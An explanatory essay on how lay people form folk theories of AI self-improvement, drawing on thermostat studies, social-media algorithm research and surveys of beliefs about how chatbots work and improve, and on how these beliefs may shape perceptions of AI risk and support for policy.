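# Lay folk theories of AI self-improvement: how they form and how they shape public perception of risk

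## What folk theories are, and what "self-improvement" can mean

A folk theory is an informal explanation, held without technical training, of how a system works and what it will do. People have folk theories of disease, the economy, household machines and artificial intelligence (AI). Some folk theories of AI concern how it improves, such as that it learns from every conversation, that engineers add each new ability by hand, or that it rewrites its own code. These theories may affect public opinion, because someone who thinks AI improves only when engineers work on it has less reason to fear losing control of it than someone who thinks it can improve alone.

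In a classic study of folk theories, *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two explanations of what the dial does. In the feedback theory, the thermostat measures the temperature of the room and switches the furnace on and off to keep it steady. The furnace runs at a single rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer but no hotter. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat comes out, the way a tap controls water. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, told Kempton that turning it up was like "stepping on the gas pedal". Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong.

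Each theory leads to different habits. Someone with the feedback theory who comes home to a cold house sets the dial to the temperature she wants and waits. Someone with the valve theory turns it well past that point to get heat faster, turns it down later, and may keep adjusting it all day to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Kempton found both patterns in hourly records that Princeton researchers had collected over two years from 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed around waking, noon and the evening, while in another it changed at least hourly whenever someone was likely to be awake and ranged from 61 to 85°F over the two years. Kempton had no interviews with the families in those houses, so the link from theory to habit is an inference, and Kempton concedes that a family disagreement over the temperature could produce the same frequent changes.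 *Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (2022) added data from 47 flats, where 49 percent of households used their radiator controls as expected under the feedback theory. It also inferred the theories from the settings.

Nobody knows how common the valve theory is. Of the 12 people in Kempton's focused interviews, two gave it in full and at least three in part. In a Welsh study of 38 new houses, 62 percent of residents said that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would have set the dial above the target temperature, depending on which comparisons the researchers had raised beforehand. From this, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The variation among the students shows a risk in studying folk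 theories by questionnaire, since the preceding question can change which theory a person uses.

The valve theory is wrong about the furnace, but it serves people rather well. It implies that one should turn the heat up when the weather gets colder, which is right in many houses because drafts and uneven heating leave the outlying rooms cold. It also implies, correctly, that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman told Kempton that her husband had used the more accurate feedback theory to reach the wrong conclusion that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, because the furnace must then reheat everything in the house. The valve theory does, however, encourage a good deal of needless adjustment, and it wastes fuel when people forget to turn the dial back. Similarly, a person might have a mistaken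 picture of how AI improves and still favor a sensible rule, or have a fairly accurate picture and draw a bad conclusion from it.

### What counts as a folk theory

In Kempton's term "folk theory," "folk" means that a social group shares the explanation and that people acquire it from everyday experience or from one another. "Theory" means that the explanation uses abstractions that apply to many similar cases, allow predictions and guide behavior. Bill's explanation fits this definition. When Kempton suggested the burner of a gas stove as a similar device and asked for others, Bill named electric mixers, gas pedals and faucets. He excluded light switches because they are either on or off.

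A mental model is the working picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, gives the example of a glass of water spilled on a table: people can imagine what happens next and judge fairly well whether the water will reach the edge. Mental models overlap with folk theories, and researchers distinguish the two in different ways. The simplest distinction is that a mental model becomes a folk theory once a person puts it into words or shares it with others. Gentner treats mental models as the more specific of the two. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, add that folk theories, unlike mental models, can include the motives of the people who built a system. A person's account of how AI improves may well include a view of what AI companies want, and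 that view could frighten or reassure them as much as their beliefs about the technology.

Mental models can fail badly in unusual conditions. Gentner describes the start of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, when operators saw high pressure in the reactor's coolant, concluded that there was too much coolant, and pumped large amounts away. In fact there was dangerously little, and the pressure came from coolant turning to steam.

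Unlike a folk theory, an attitude is a leaning for or against something. "AI makes me uneasy" expresses an attitude but doesn't explain how AI works. A factual error is a single false belief, such as a wrong release date for a chatbot, and one correct fact can replace it. Folk theories are harder to correct. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to convince a husband or wife that turning up the thermostat does not heat the house faster. Kempton thought they had offered a single belief when a whole theory had to change, and that the old theory already worked well enough for the person who held it. Bill worked out a partial feedback theory for himself during his interview, to explain why his parents' furnace switched on and off at night. Seven months later, he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before.

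Kempton distinguishes folk theories from scientific ones by where they come from and who uses them. Specialists use scientific theories and learn them from the scientific literature or from controlled experiments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science has an entry on "intuitive theories", a close relative of folk theories. It says that they are nearly always about causes, and that they typically have large gaps their holders do not notice and avoid precise mathematics. They also typically distort, for instance by treating an exponential process as if it were linear. A related tendency, exponential growth bias, leads people to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor. This bias will matter for any process in which improvement is supposed to lead to further improvement.

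Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, whoever is doing it, and notes that the same researcher can hold both an informal and a technical account. The word therefore doesn't imply ignorance. For a study of public opinion, the narrower sense of laypeople's informal explanations is more useful, since most of the public has only the informal account.

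A serious objection is that lay people may not have theories at all. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued that an apparent naive theory of physics is really a loose collection of fragments, each triggered by a particular kind of situation. Kempton thought the heating interviews showed more connection than that, but granted that the word "theory" might suggest too much consistency. Gentner's summary of later work partly supports diSessa. Many novices give completely different explanations for a towel drying in the sun and a puddle evaporating, and never notice that the two are the same phenomenon. A person could likewise believe both that AI only repeats what people have fed into it and that it will soon outgrow everyone, and use each belief in a different setting.

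This makes polls harder to interpret. Bill told Kempton, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me." Asking survey respondents whether they agree with a statement about AI improving itself may likewise create the opinion that the survey records. A forced-choice question, which makes respondents pick between stated alternatives, can show which of two explanations they prefer, but not whether they held either one before the interview.

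### From thermostats to algorithms

In the 2010s, research on folk theories turned to social networks, where algorithms choose which posts each user sees. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. One question was whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would show up in the user's feed. The study found that 62.5 percent of the participants did not know that an algorithm filtered the feed. Some thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too seldom, and many assumed, in some cases wrongly, that their friends had chosen to leave them out. When the researchers showed them the hidden posts, the first reactions were surprise and anger.

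Eslami's 2016 follow-up, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, moved from whether people knew about the filter to how they thought it worked. Interviews with 40 users yielded ten folk theories, and users made plans that depended on them. In other work that Eslami and colleagues cite, for example, some teenagers who believed that Facebook ranked posts with commercial keywords higher added product names to their own posts to get them seen. A sample of 40 can show that a theory exists but gives little evidence of how widespread it is. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected the metaphors that 3,375 people used for the Facebook feed and for Twitter, then used further samples of 1,547 and 1,597 to group the metaphors statistically into underlying theories.

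Some folk theories are about changes that users expect but have not yet experienced. In their review of this literature, Popowski and colleagues mention users who resisted a move away from chronological feeds because they feared what would follow. This example is closer to advanced AI than the thermostat is, because people are theorizing about something they expect but cannot yet observe.

Theories of this kind now also guide decisions about physical safety. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers of partly self-driving cars, 12 of them in Teslas. The drivers attributed the cars' odd behavior to what the system could "see" or to the system being overwhelmed. One avoided using the autopilot in crowded tourist areas for that reason. Another thought the system stopped working on long empty roads in North Dakota and Montana because it needed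 a minimum of input to keep running. The drivers could watch how the car behaved, but they had no good way to check their theories.

Popowski and colleagues tested how much watching a system helps people understand it. They showed 1,250 people social media feeds sorted by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked them to predict which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted well when the algorithm followed a single concept that they already had and applied it roughly as they would themselves. This held even for algorithms built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance. So lay people can understand a complex system if they see its output and it follows an idea they recognize. AI self-improvement is much harder to observe than a thermostat, whose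 owner feels the result within the hour, because hardly anyone outside the AI companies can watch one AI system help build another.

### Five things that "AI improves itself" can mean

AI self-improvement refers to any process in which an AI system helps make itself or its successors more capable. In everyday use, the term covers at least five processes, in which the system's own contribution ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how language models work. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the model text, compares its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the one that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Further training with examples and human ratings adjusts the same weights. Lin explains that the weights are then fixed, and the model does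 not keep learning while people use it.

| What people may mean | What changes | What the AI system contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment during training | The weights, before release | Predictions for the training program to correct | A model predicts the next word across billions of sentences and makes fewer and fewer mistakes |
| Adaptation to a user | The conversation so far, or a separate store of notes | Use of what the user has told it | A chatbot stops suggesting meat dishes to someone who has mentioned being vegetarian |
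| Retraining on user data | The weights of a later version | Logs of its past conversations | A company trains next year's model partly on this year's chats |
| AI doing part of AI research | The code and experiments behind later models | Skilled work under human direction | A coding model writes some of the software that trains its successor |
| Recursive self-improvement | Each successor, and with it the ability to build the next | Most or all of the research | A model designs a better model, which then designs a better one still |

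A user could easily confuse several of these. A chatbot that recalls last week's conversation appears to have learned from it, and in one sense it has, since many products keep notes on their users. But the model's weights have not changed, and it is no more capable than before. Lin lists trusting this apparent learning too much among the common mistakes about memory. The opposite mistake is to conclude that nothing a user types can ever affect the weights, when the company may keep its logs and use them to train a later version.

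For questions of danger, the most important distinction is between AI doing part of AI research and recursive self-improvement, in which each more capable system is better at producing the next one. Specialists disagree about where to draw the line. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes how use of the term surged on social media after the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing or co-writing 80 percent of the company's code by May 2026, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. OpenAI, a rival, wrote that it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. Others replied that coding agents that engineers direct and evaluate are still far from agents that run the whole enterprise. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power as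 obstacles. The article itself calls recursive self-improvement distant, but it also opposes a pause in AI research, which may influence its assessment.

A made-up example shows what the word "recursive" adds. Suppose that AI tools speed up research by a fixed amount, so that a new generation of models arrives every twelve months instead of every eighteen. Progress is faster but steady. Now suppose that each generation halves the time needed to build the next, from twelve months to six, then three, and so on. All the generations, however many there are, arrive within two years of the start. Real research doesn't follow a fixed ratio, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which would slow the series down or stop it.

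The idea is much older than current AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did such work better than people would also be better at designing machines, including its own replacement. People usually call the result an "intelligence explosion".

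Current debate places this process between two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some surveys call expert-level or human-level AI, matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence, which surveys sometimes call superhuman AI, far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it is called fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes many years. Good's argument gives a reason to expect a takeoff but doesn't establish how long it would take, which depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next.

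### From belief to policy

These distinctions matter to the public if, as is plausible, people's beliefs about how AI improves affect their risk perception, and their risk perception affects their support for safety policy. Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how bad a harm is, together with the feeling that goes with it. Safety policy here means rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as mandatory testing, shutdown requirements, slowdowns or bans. Different beliefs should lead to different worries and different policy preferences. Someone who thinks that AI improves by absorbing private conversations would naturally worry about privacy and want a law on data. Someone who thinks that AI can design its own successors may worry about control and find a slowdown more reasonable.

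Research on other subjects gives the chain some support. Gentner quotes a 1995 study by Kempton and others on environmental questions, which found that mental models underpin people's values as well as their beliefs. Researchers have elicited folk theories of feeds, cars and chatbots, but no published study seems to have asked lay people to explain recursive self-improvement in their own words. The evidence for AI is therefore less direct, and has to come from related work such as polls about superintelligence and experiments on how people judge growth.

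The chain can also break or run in reverse. Someone who already dislikes AI may adopt the theory that best justifies the dislike. Someone with no theory may follow an elite cue, a signal from a prominent person or body that people use instead of working the matter out themselves. A person may be convinced of the danger but give it little salience (weight relative to other issues), so that it never affects her vote. People may also fail to act on what they believe. Bill was sure that turning the thermostat up high would warm his house faster, but he sometimes sat in the cold and waited because turning it up struck him as sinful.

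## What people think gives an AI its abilities

Researchers who study how lay people explain AI have mostly asked them how chatbots answer questions or learned to write. Researchers do not appear to have asked them directly about recursive self-improvement, so the nearest evidence is about where people think an AI's abilities come from and who or what adds new ones. Five explanations come up repeatedly: programmers wrote a script for the AI, it looks answers up in a database, it learns from its users, it grows up like a child, or it has a mind with intentions of its own. Someone who believes in the script or the database has little reason to expect AI to improve itself. Thinking of AI as a child or a mind gives people more reason to expect this, but they may not actually draw these conclusions.

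In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the data they released. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39 percent correctly answered that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 percent said programmers wrote down rules, and 23 percent said people typed in answers to millions of questions. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 45 percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28 percent correctly said it guesses which words come next, 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a human in the background writes each answer. Since 42 percent of the sample had never used a chatbot, many respondents may have had no view until they read the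 options.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people answer in their own words. In twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." with the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers discarded 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left about 11,790. Software sorted these by similarity of meaning into 50 clusters, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors". About a tenth of the answers fitted none of them. The 20 metaphors fall roughly into seven kinds:

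| What people compared AI to | Metaphors and their shares |
|---|---|
| A device | Tool 10%, robot 8%, computer 7% |
| A store of knowledge | Search engine 9%, library 5% |
| A mind or a person | Brain 10%, assistant 8%, teacher 3%, friend 2% |
| Something that grows or that people train | Child 4%, lifeform 2%, animal 2% |
| Something that copies or combines | Mirror 4%, synthesizer 3%, thief 0.5% |
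| A supernatural being | Genie 4%, god 1%, folklore character 1% |
| A force or a place | Future shaper 5%, unexplored realm 2% |

Search engines and libraries together make up 14 percent of the metaphors, far below the 45 percent who chose the database in the Searchlight survey. The difference in methods may explain the gap, since a list of options can suggest an answer and a metaphor may leave out the mechanism. For example, a person who compares AI to a Swiss Army knife is saying that it has many uses, but almost nothing about how it works or might improve.

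### A script written by programmers

According to the script theory, a chatbot can do something only because a programmer told it how. If it puts commas in the right places, somebody must have written a rule about commas. A third of Searchlight's respondents thought that programmers wrote rules for writing, and a fifth thought that chatbots follow prewritten responses. Both groups held some version of this theory. Mishra found that older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules, while Generation Z was the most likely to choose the correct answer.

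A looser version may be more widespread. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed and a quarter took neither side. But the statement is ambiguous. People might agree because they think programmers specified every ability, or because they have never seen a chatbot do anything until someone typed a request. More respondents might also have agreed if they had not just read, in a description of AI, that it lets machines "learn" and change and that some AI systems can work without human supervision.

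The script theory was correct for earlier chatbots, which followed strict hand-written rules, as a narrator explains to participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Current models learned to write from an enormous quantity of text, though people still shape their behavior in other ways. The 23 percent who thought that people typed in millions of answers were exaggerating a real step, the further training on examples and human ratings. Companies also put standing instructions and filters around the finished model, and some of these work much like a script. Lin gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the company's own app, filters outside the model interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is also in the model's weights, and outside groups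 have reduced it by training the model further or editing the weights.

Most of a model's abilities lie in its weights, which are set during training, so an AI system that helps build a better one does so mainly by working on the next model's training. Someone who believes that programmers write every ability would instead expect AI to improve only as fast as programmers work, and to stop improving when they stop. Self-improvement would seem either impossible or a matter of the program rewriting its own code. If that person then read that AI now writes most of an AI company's code, they could move quickly from complacency to alarm.

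### A database that it looks things up in

Many people think a chatbot works like a search engine, searching a large database for the answer that matches the question. This was the most popular explanation in the Searchlight survey, and experience with chatbots seems to do little to change people's minds. Among regular users, 44 percent chose the database explanation and only 27 percent chose word prediction, almost the same as in the whole sample.

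People expressed the same idea in early interviews. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), some users did not know where a chatbot's answers came from, and several others thought it took them from the top results of a web search. Four of the 12 ChatGPT users in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described it as a tool for mining or scraping data, although they also mentioned prediction.

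Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* They interviewed 19 chatbot users in July and August 2023, 18 of whom used ChatGPT, and asked each to draw what happens to a message after the user sends it. Eight drew what the paper calls a "super searcher". One woman said the system breaks her message into keywords, searches its database for them and tries to combine what it finds into an answer. Some of the eight also expected hand-written rules or human helpers to play a part, which shows how easily people can combine the idea of a script with that of a database. Four participants saw the process as more or less magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that produces its answer word by word.

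*Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026) presents an educational jigsaw puzzle with a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database". The card explains that a model acquires knowledge from the texts it processes in training but keeps neither the texts nor the knowledge as separate entries. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones, but according to Lin, most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources.

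The database theory has also become less wrong since those early interviews. Many chatbots can now search the web and feed the results into the model, so users who see this happen are seeing a real lookup. The model still writes the answer itself, and according to the puzzle card, that answer may not match what the search found. A survey question about looking up "the exact answer" therefore has a clear correct response, but a person who gets it wrong may still have a fairly good idea of how the whole product behaves.

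In the theory that AI is a database, it gets better when someone adds to it. It can know everything that people have written down but can't go beyond it, and the idea of a database designing a better database makes little sense. Lin describes several systems that did go beyond the human record. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with a program that scores its proposals, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Lin notes that this approach works best where something can check the results against explicit criteria. Parts of AI research meet this condition, since a test can often show whether a change has made a model better.

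Those who chose the correct answer may still underestimate AI. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes what a language model does at each step, but Lin warns that people often treat it as proof that the model can't do anything impressive. In one example, a language model that could query genetics databases scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models that also predicted words but had no such tools scored at most 0.44. A person could understand word prediction and still dismiss self-improvement as firmly as someone who thinks the model looks up its answers in a database.

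### A system that learns from its users

Zhang and colleagues' interview participants also drew how they thought ChatGPT improved, which is closer to self-improvement than anything in the Searchlight survey. Ten of the 19 thought that the text users type becomes training data and can influence later answers. Eight thought that the system or its staff use this text to judge whether the user was satisfied, and that the system learns to give more answers like the successful ones.

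Asking people how a chatbot answers doesn't reveal how they think it improves. Of the eight people who drew a super searcher, four thought that user input became training data and four thought that it only indicated quality. One of the eight combined the ideas of searching and learning from users, expecting each conversation to be added to the database that the chatbot searches.

The ten also disagreed about who benefits from user input. Eight thought it improves a general model that everyone uses, while two thought it improves a personal one. One of those two had noticed that the answers got much better during a conversation. The other hesitated to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil her model's training.

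Neither woman was training a model, but both had noticed or anticipated a real effect. Answers improve during a conversation because the model has more material to work with, and the improvement disappears when that material does. If a product keeps notes on its user, a stranger's messages could change the answers the account's owner receives. The participants who thought in terms of training data were also right, since in 2023 OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations for training by default. Most of the participants didn't know they could opt out.

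The study is limited as evidence about the public in 2026. It is three years old, most participants used chatbots at least weekly, and 19 interviews can't show how common a belief is. But it does show that people without technical training can form a theory of how AI improves, sometimes from a single observation.

In this theory, AI learns from its users. It may seem to improve by itself because nobody programs each new ability, but it depends on people, so a chatbot improves faster with more users and not at all without them. The theory also gives no reason for improvement to speed up on its own, since a system that has learned a lot from its users need not get better at learning. Someone who believes the theory might reasonably conclude that the public could slow AI down by refusing to share its data, but that would do little to stop a company whose AI systems were already carrying out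 its research.

### A growing child

Some people go further and think of AI as something that develops. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues compared it to a child that "absorbs and learns from those around it" and can eventually create things on its own. Unlike a system that merely collects data from its users, a child is expected to become independent of its parents.

About 4 percent of the metaphors were of this kind, and the share rose over the study period. Another 2 percent compared AI to a plant, an ecosystem or some other lifeform, which the researchers describe as able to "self-propagate and grow, potentially beyond human control". These metaphors are the closest the study comes to a spontaneous lay idea of self-improvement, but the share that express that idea may be below 2 percent. One person wrote of a tree of knowledge that grows continuously. Another wrote that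 AI is like a plant because it uses the resources around it to produce a flower or a fruit, which describes how AI turns input into output, not how it makes itself more capable.

A further 2 percent mentioned animals, usually ones that people train. One participant explained that you show a dog a trick and reward it for doing well, and the dog improves. This is a decent description of how companies train models on human ratings, probably better than the comparison to a child, because the dog's improvement depends on a trainer who decides what counts as doing well. Another participant, who was more wary, compared AI to a tame wolf.

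Unlike a child, who keeps learning, a model gains abilities suddenly when the company releases a new version, which may be a different model.

Comparing AI to a child also gives a misleading picture of self-improvement. Children take many years to grow up, become about as capable as their parents, and cannot redesign their own brains. A person who thinks of AI as a child may well expect it to surpass its makers one day but still imagine that this will take a generation, with plenty of time to bring it up properly. Recursive self-improvement has no such natural pace, and there is no reason it would stop at the level of a human adult.

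### A mind with its own intentions

People can believe that AI thinks without believing that it wants anything. Ten percent of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a brain, and one participant added that this brain works without emotions. Some secondary school students in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* also compared generative AI to a brain, because it collects data and makes it meaningful, while others called it a friend.

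Americans described AI in increasingly human terms during the period that Cheng and colleagues studied. Their measures of human-likeness and warmth rose by 34 and 41 percent, while perceived competence fell by 8 percent. People more often compared AI to teachers, friends, assistants, robots, children and gods, and less often to computers, search engines, mirrors and synthesizers.

The researchers derived these scores from the wording of the metaphors. For human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" therefore counts as human-like, because teachers are people, even if the writer meant only that AI explains things well. For warmth and competence, they measured how close in meaning each metaphor was to lists of words that people associate with those qualities. The scores run from -1 to 1, so a 41 percent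 rise from a low starting point may be a small change. The trend looks real, but it only describes how people talk about AI, and the data end in August 2024.

For *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, the survey company Verasight asked American adults in September 2025 whether their main AI assistant "has intentions". Thirty-seven percent thought that it probably or definitely does, 47 percent that it probably or definitely does not, and 16 percent were unsure. These figures come from only 353 of the survey's 1,519 respondents, perhaps because the question makes sense only to people who have an AI assistant. The margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, so the share of believers could be anywhere from about 30 to 44 percent and the share of doubters from about 40 to 54 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the survey can't establish which view is more common, but it does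 suggest that belief in AI intentions is far from rare.

It is also unclear what people mean when they say an AI assistant has intentions. They might mean that it wants things, that it works toward the goal its user has set, or that the company behind it wants the user's money. Eom and colleagues' survey results are similarly hard to interpret. Only 22 percent of respondents agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20 percent that it can tell right from wrong, yet 65 percent agreed that it should bear responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. Some respondents may have been thinking of the companies. Others may hold AI responsible at some times and regard it as a mere machine at others.

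Lin argues that people on both sides of this question confuse competence with agency. Some wrongly take a system's skill at a task or its fluent, friendly language as evidence that it has beliefs or desires, while others wrongly assume that it lacks skill because it lacks a human mind. Lin thinks current systems have no unified, human-like intentions. But a company can still connect a model to tools and feed it the results of each action, so that the whole system makes a series of decisions in pursuit of a goal.

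Of the five explanations, the belief that AI has intentions makes self-improvement easiest to imagine, because a mind that wants something might want to become more capable in order to get it. People who reject this belief may wrongly conclude that AI will never improve itself because it has no wish to. The process only requires a company to set its AI systems to work on building their successors.

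### How deep the theories go

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work much better than they do. They found that people's confidence drops sharply once they have to produce a detailed explanation. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, gives the example of a refrigerator. Most people would say they know how one works, but few could explain it step by step. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion. This suggests that trying to explain something reveals a gap in that particular explanation and also reminds people how little they know in general.

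Explanations from the system itself may not solve the problem. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people received explanations of an AI system's decisions. They felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

The American public shows a similar gap between confidence and knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026, using quotas and weights to match the population because the sample was not random. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got an average of 48 percent right, while random guessing between two answers would average 50 percent. If they could also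 answer "don't know", the result is less damning, because that answer lowers the score without showing a false belief. Either way, most of those who felt they understood the basics can't have done very well.

Vocabulary is a poor substitute for a test of how well people understand AI. YouGov found in April 2026 that 34 percent of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for (large language model), but a person can know the abbreviation and still believe that an AI looks up its answers in a database, or understand word prediction well without having heard the term.

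Some people have no explanation until somebody asks for one. One woman in a study by Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT every day, for everything from programming to therapy, and drew it as a black box. "I just use it," she told them. "I mean, I never thought about that before." Shallow ideas can still matter, since people vote and answer polls based on them, but they probably don't determine much of what people think about AI. In the data from Cheng and colleagues, demographics and the use of AI tools accounted for 12 percent of the variation in trust in AI. Which of the 20 metaphors a person had used accounted for only another 3 percent, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence accounted for a further 6.

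The illusion of understanding is probably worse for self-improvement than for chatbots. People may feel they understand "AI will build better AI" because every word is familiar. Researchers could test this with Rozenblit and Keil's method by asking people how well they understand the process, having them explain step by step how one system would produce a better one, and then asking again how well they understand it.

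Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to close the gap. Of the daily users, 82 percent told the Rutgers researchers that they understood the basics, but daily users scored 49 percent, one point above the overall average. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, concluded that use appears to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't prove this, because people who are confident about technology may also take up AI earlier.

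## How people arrive at their theories

If daily use teaches people so little about how AI works, their theories must come partly from elsewhere. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analyzed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots, and found that people form theories in three ways. They interpret terms such as "machine learning", draw conclusions from what a chatbot does when they use it, and compare it to familiar objects. None of this shows them the research inside an AI company, so they depend on fiction, the news and what prominent people say to learn about it. These sources therefore probably matter more for theories of self-improvement than for theories of chatbots.

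### Terms, use and analogies

Someone who hears that a chatbot runs on "machine learning" can build a theory from the word "learning" alone. People learn continuously, from experience and often without a teacher, so the word suggests that a chatbot does too, although its weights stay fixed while people use it. Specialists encourage this reading when they describe AI in human terms. Lin cites research showing that such descriptions have become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage amplifies them. The term "self-improvement" can also mislead, because it suggests one system working on itself, while the process that worries specialists is one system building a different and better one.

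Some lay theories began as expert arguments. Lin gives the examples of "stochastic parrots", originally shorthand for a broad critique of large language models, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web", an analogy with file compression. Each made a limited point, but became a folk theory when people repeated it as a full account of what AI is. Technical terms can only shape the theories of people who have heard them, however. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* cites earlier British research in which only 9 percent of respondents knew the term "machine learning".

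Using an AI system gives people more evidence about how it works, but they interpret the same output in different ways. Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, asked 20 people to explain pictures made by Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into images. Some participants reasoned inductively, from the pictures to a general idea of how the program worked, while others reasoned deductively, using a general idea to explain the pictures. Participants arrived at a wide range of theories, including some in which the program had "mental states".

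The same team showed 20 participants 20 images each for *How do people experience the images created by generative artificial intelligence?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and colleagues, 2025), along with heat maps of the parts of each image that mattered most for particular words. Participants found many of the images strange. When they could not work out why the program had drawn something in a certain way, some belittled the program, some credited it with superior abilities, and some revised their first impression of the picture.

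People's theories depend partly on what they already know. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarizes another study by some of the same researchers, in which people with a computing background or long experience of chatbots treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, which left them with a general fear of AI. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) were similarly divided over flattering or authoritative replies. Some thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others insisted it was only predicting text.

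Users rely on analogies to fill in what they have not seen. Familiar things improve in different ways: a library adds books, a child grows up, and a phone installs updates. A person who compares a chatbot to one of these to explain how it answers questions may also assume, without noticing, that it improves in the same way.

People also get theories from one another. Popowski and colleagues mention "algorithmic gossip", through which users spread theories about social media feeds. Perry and Ammari cite a study of Chinese social media users who worked out shared theories of what makes a post visible and then used them to promote posts together. Those users could at least see whether a post had spread. A group that swaps theories about AI research has no such test, so a theory could become popular because it is memorable or suits the group's existing opinions.

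### An overnight improvement

Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to write arithmetic quizzes. On Monday it gets several fractions wrong, and on Tuesday it gets them all right. She might conclude that it learned from her corrections, that engineers released a new version, or that it rewrote itself overnight. All three explanations fit what she saw, and so does the possibility that nothing changed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the chatbot usually picks among them partly at random, so the same model can give a bad answer one day and a good one the next.

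| Explanation | What must have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "It learned from me" | The product kept her corrections and used them again | The errors return when she turns off the chatbot's memory and starts a new conversation |
| "Engineers released a new version" | The company changed the model, its instructions or its tools | Other users see the same improvement, and the company announces a release |
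| "It rewrote itself" | An AI system did most or all of the work behind the change | Company records show who or what designed, tested and approved it |
| "Nothing changed" | She got a better answer by chance | Errors reappear as often as before when she repeats the question many times |

The teacher could test the first and last explanations herself in half an hour. She would need other users or a company announcement to test the second, and the absence of an announcement would prove little, because a company can change a chatbot's instructions without telling anyone. She has no way to test the third. Lin's account of how these products work rules out its most literal version, in which the model changed its own weights while chatting with her, but she can't learn from it how much an AI system contributed to a new version.

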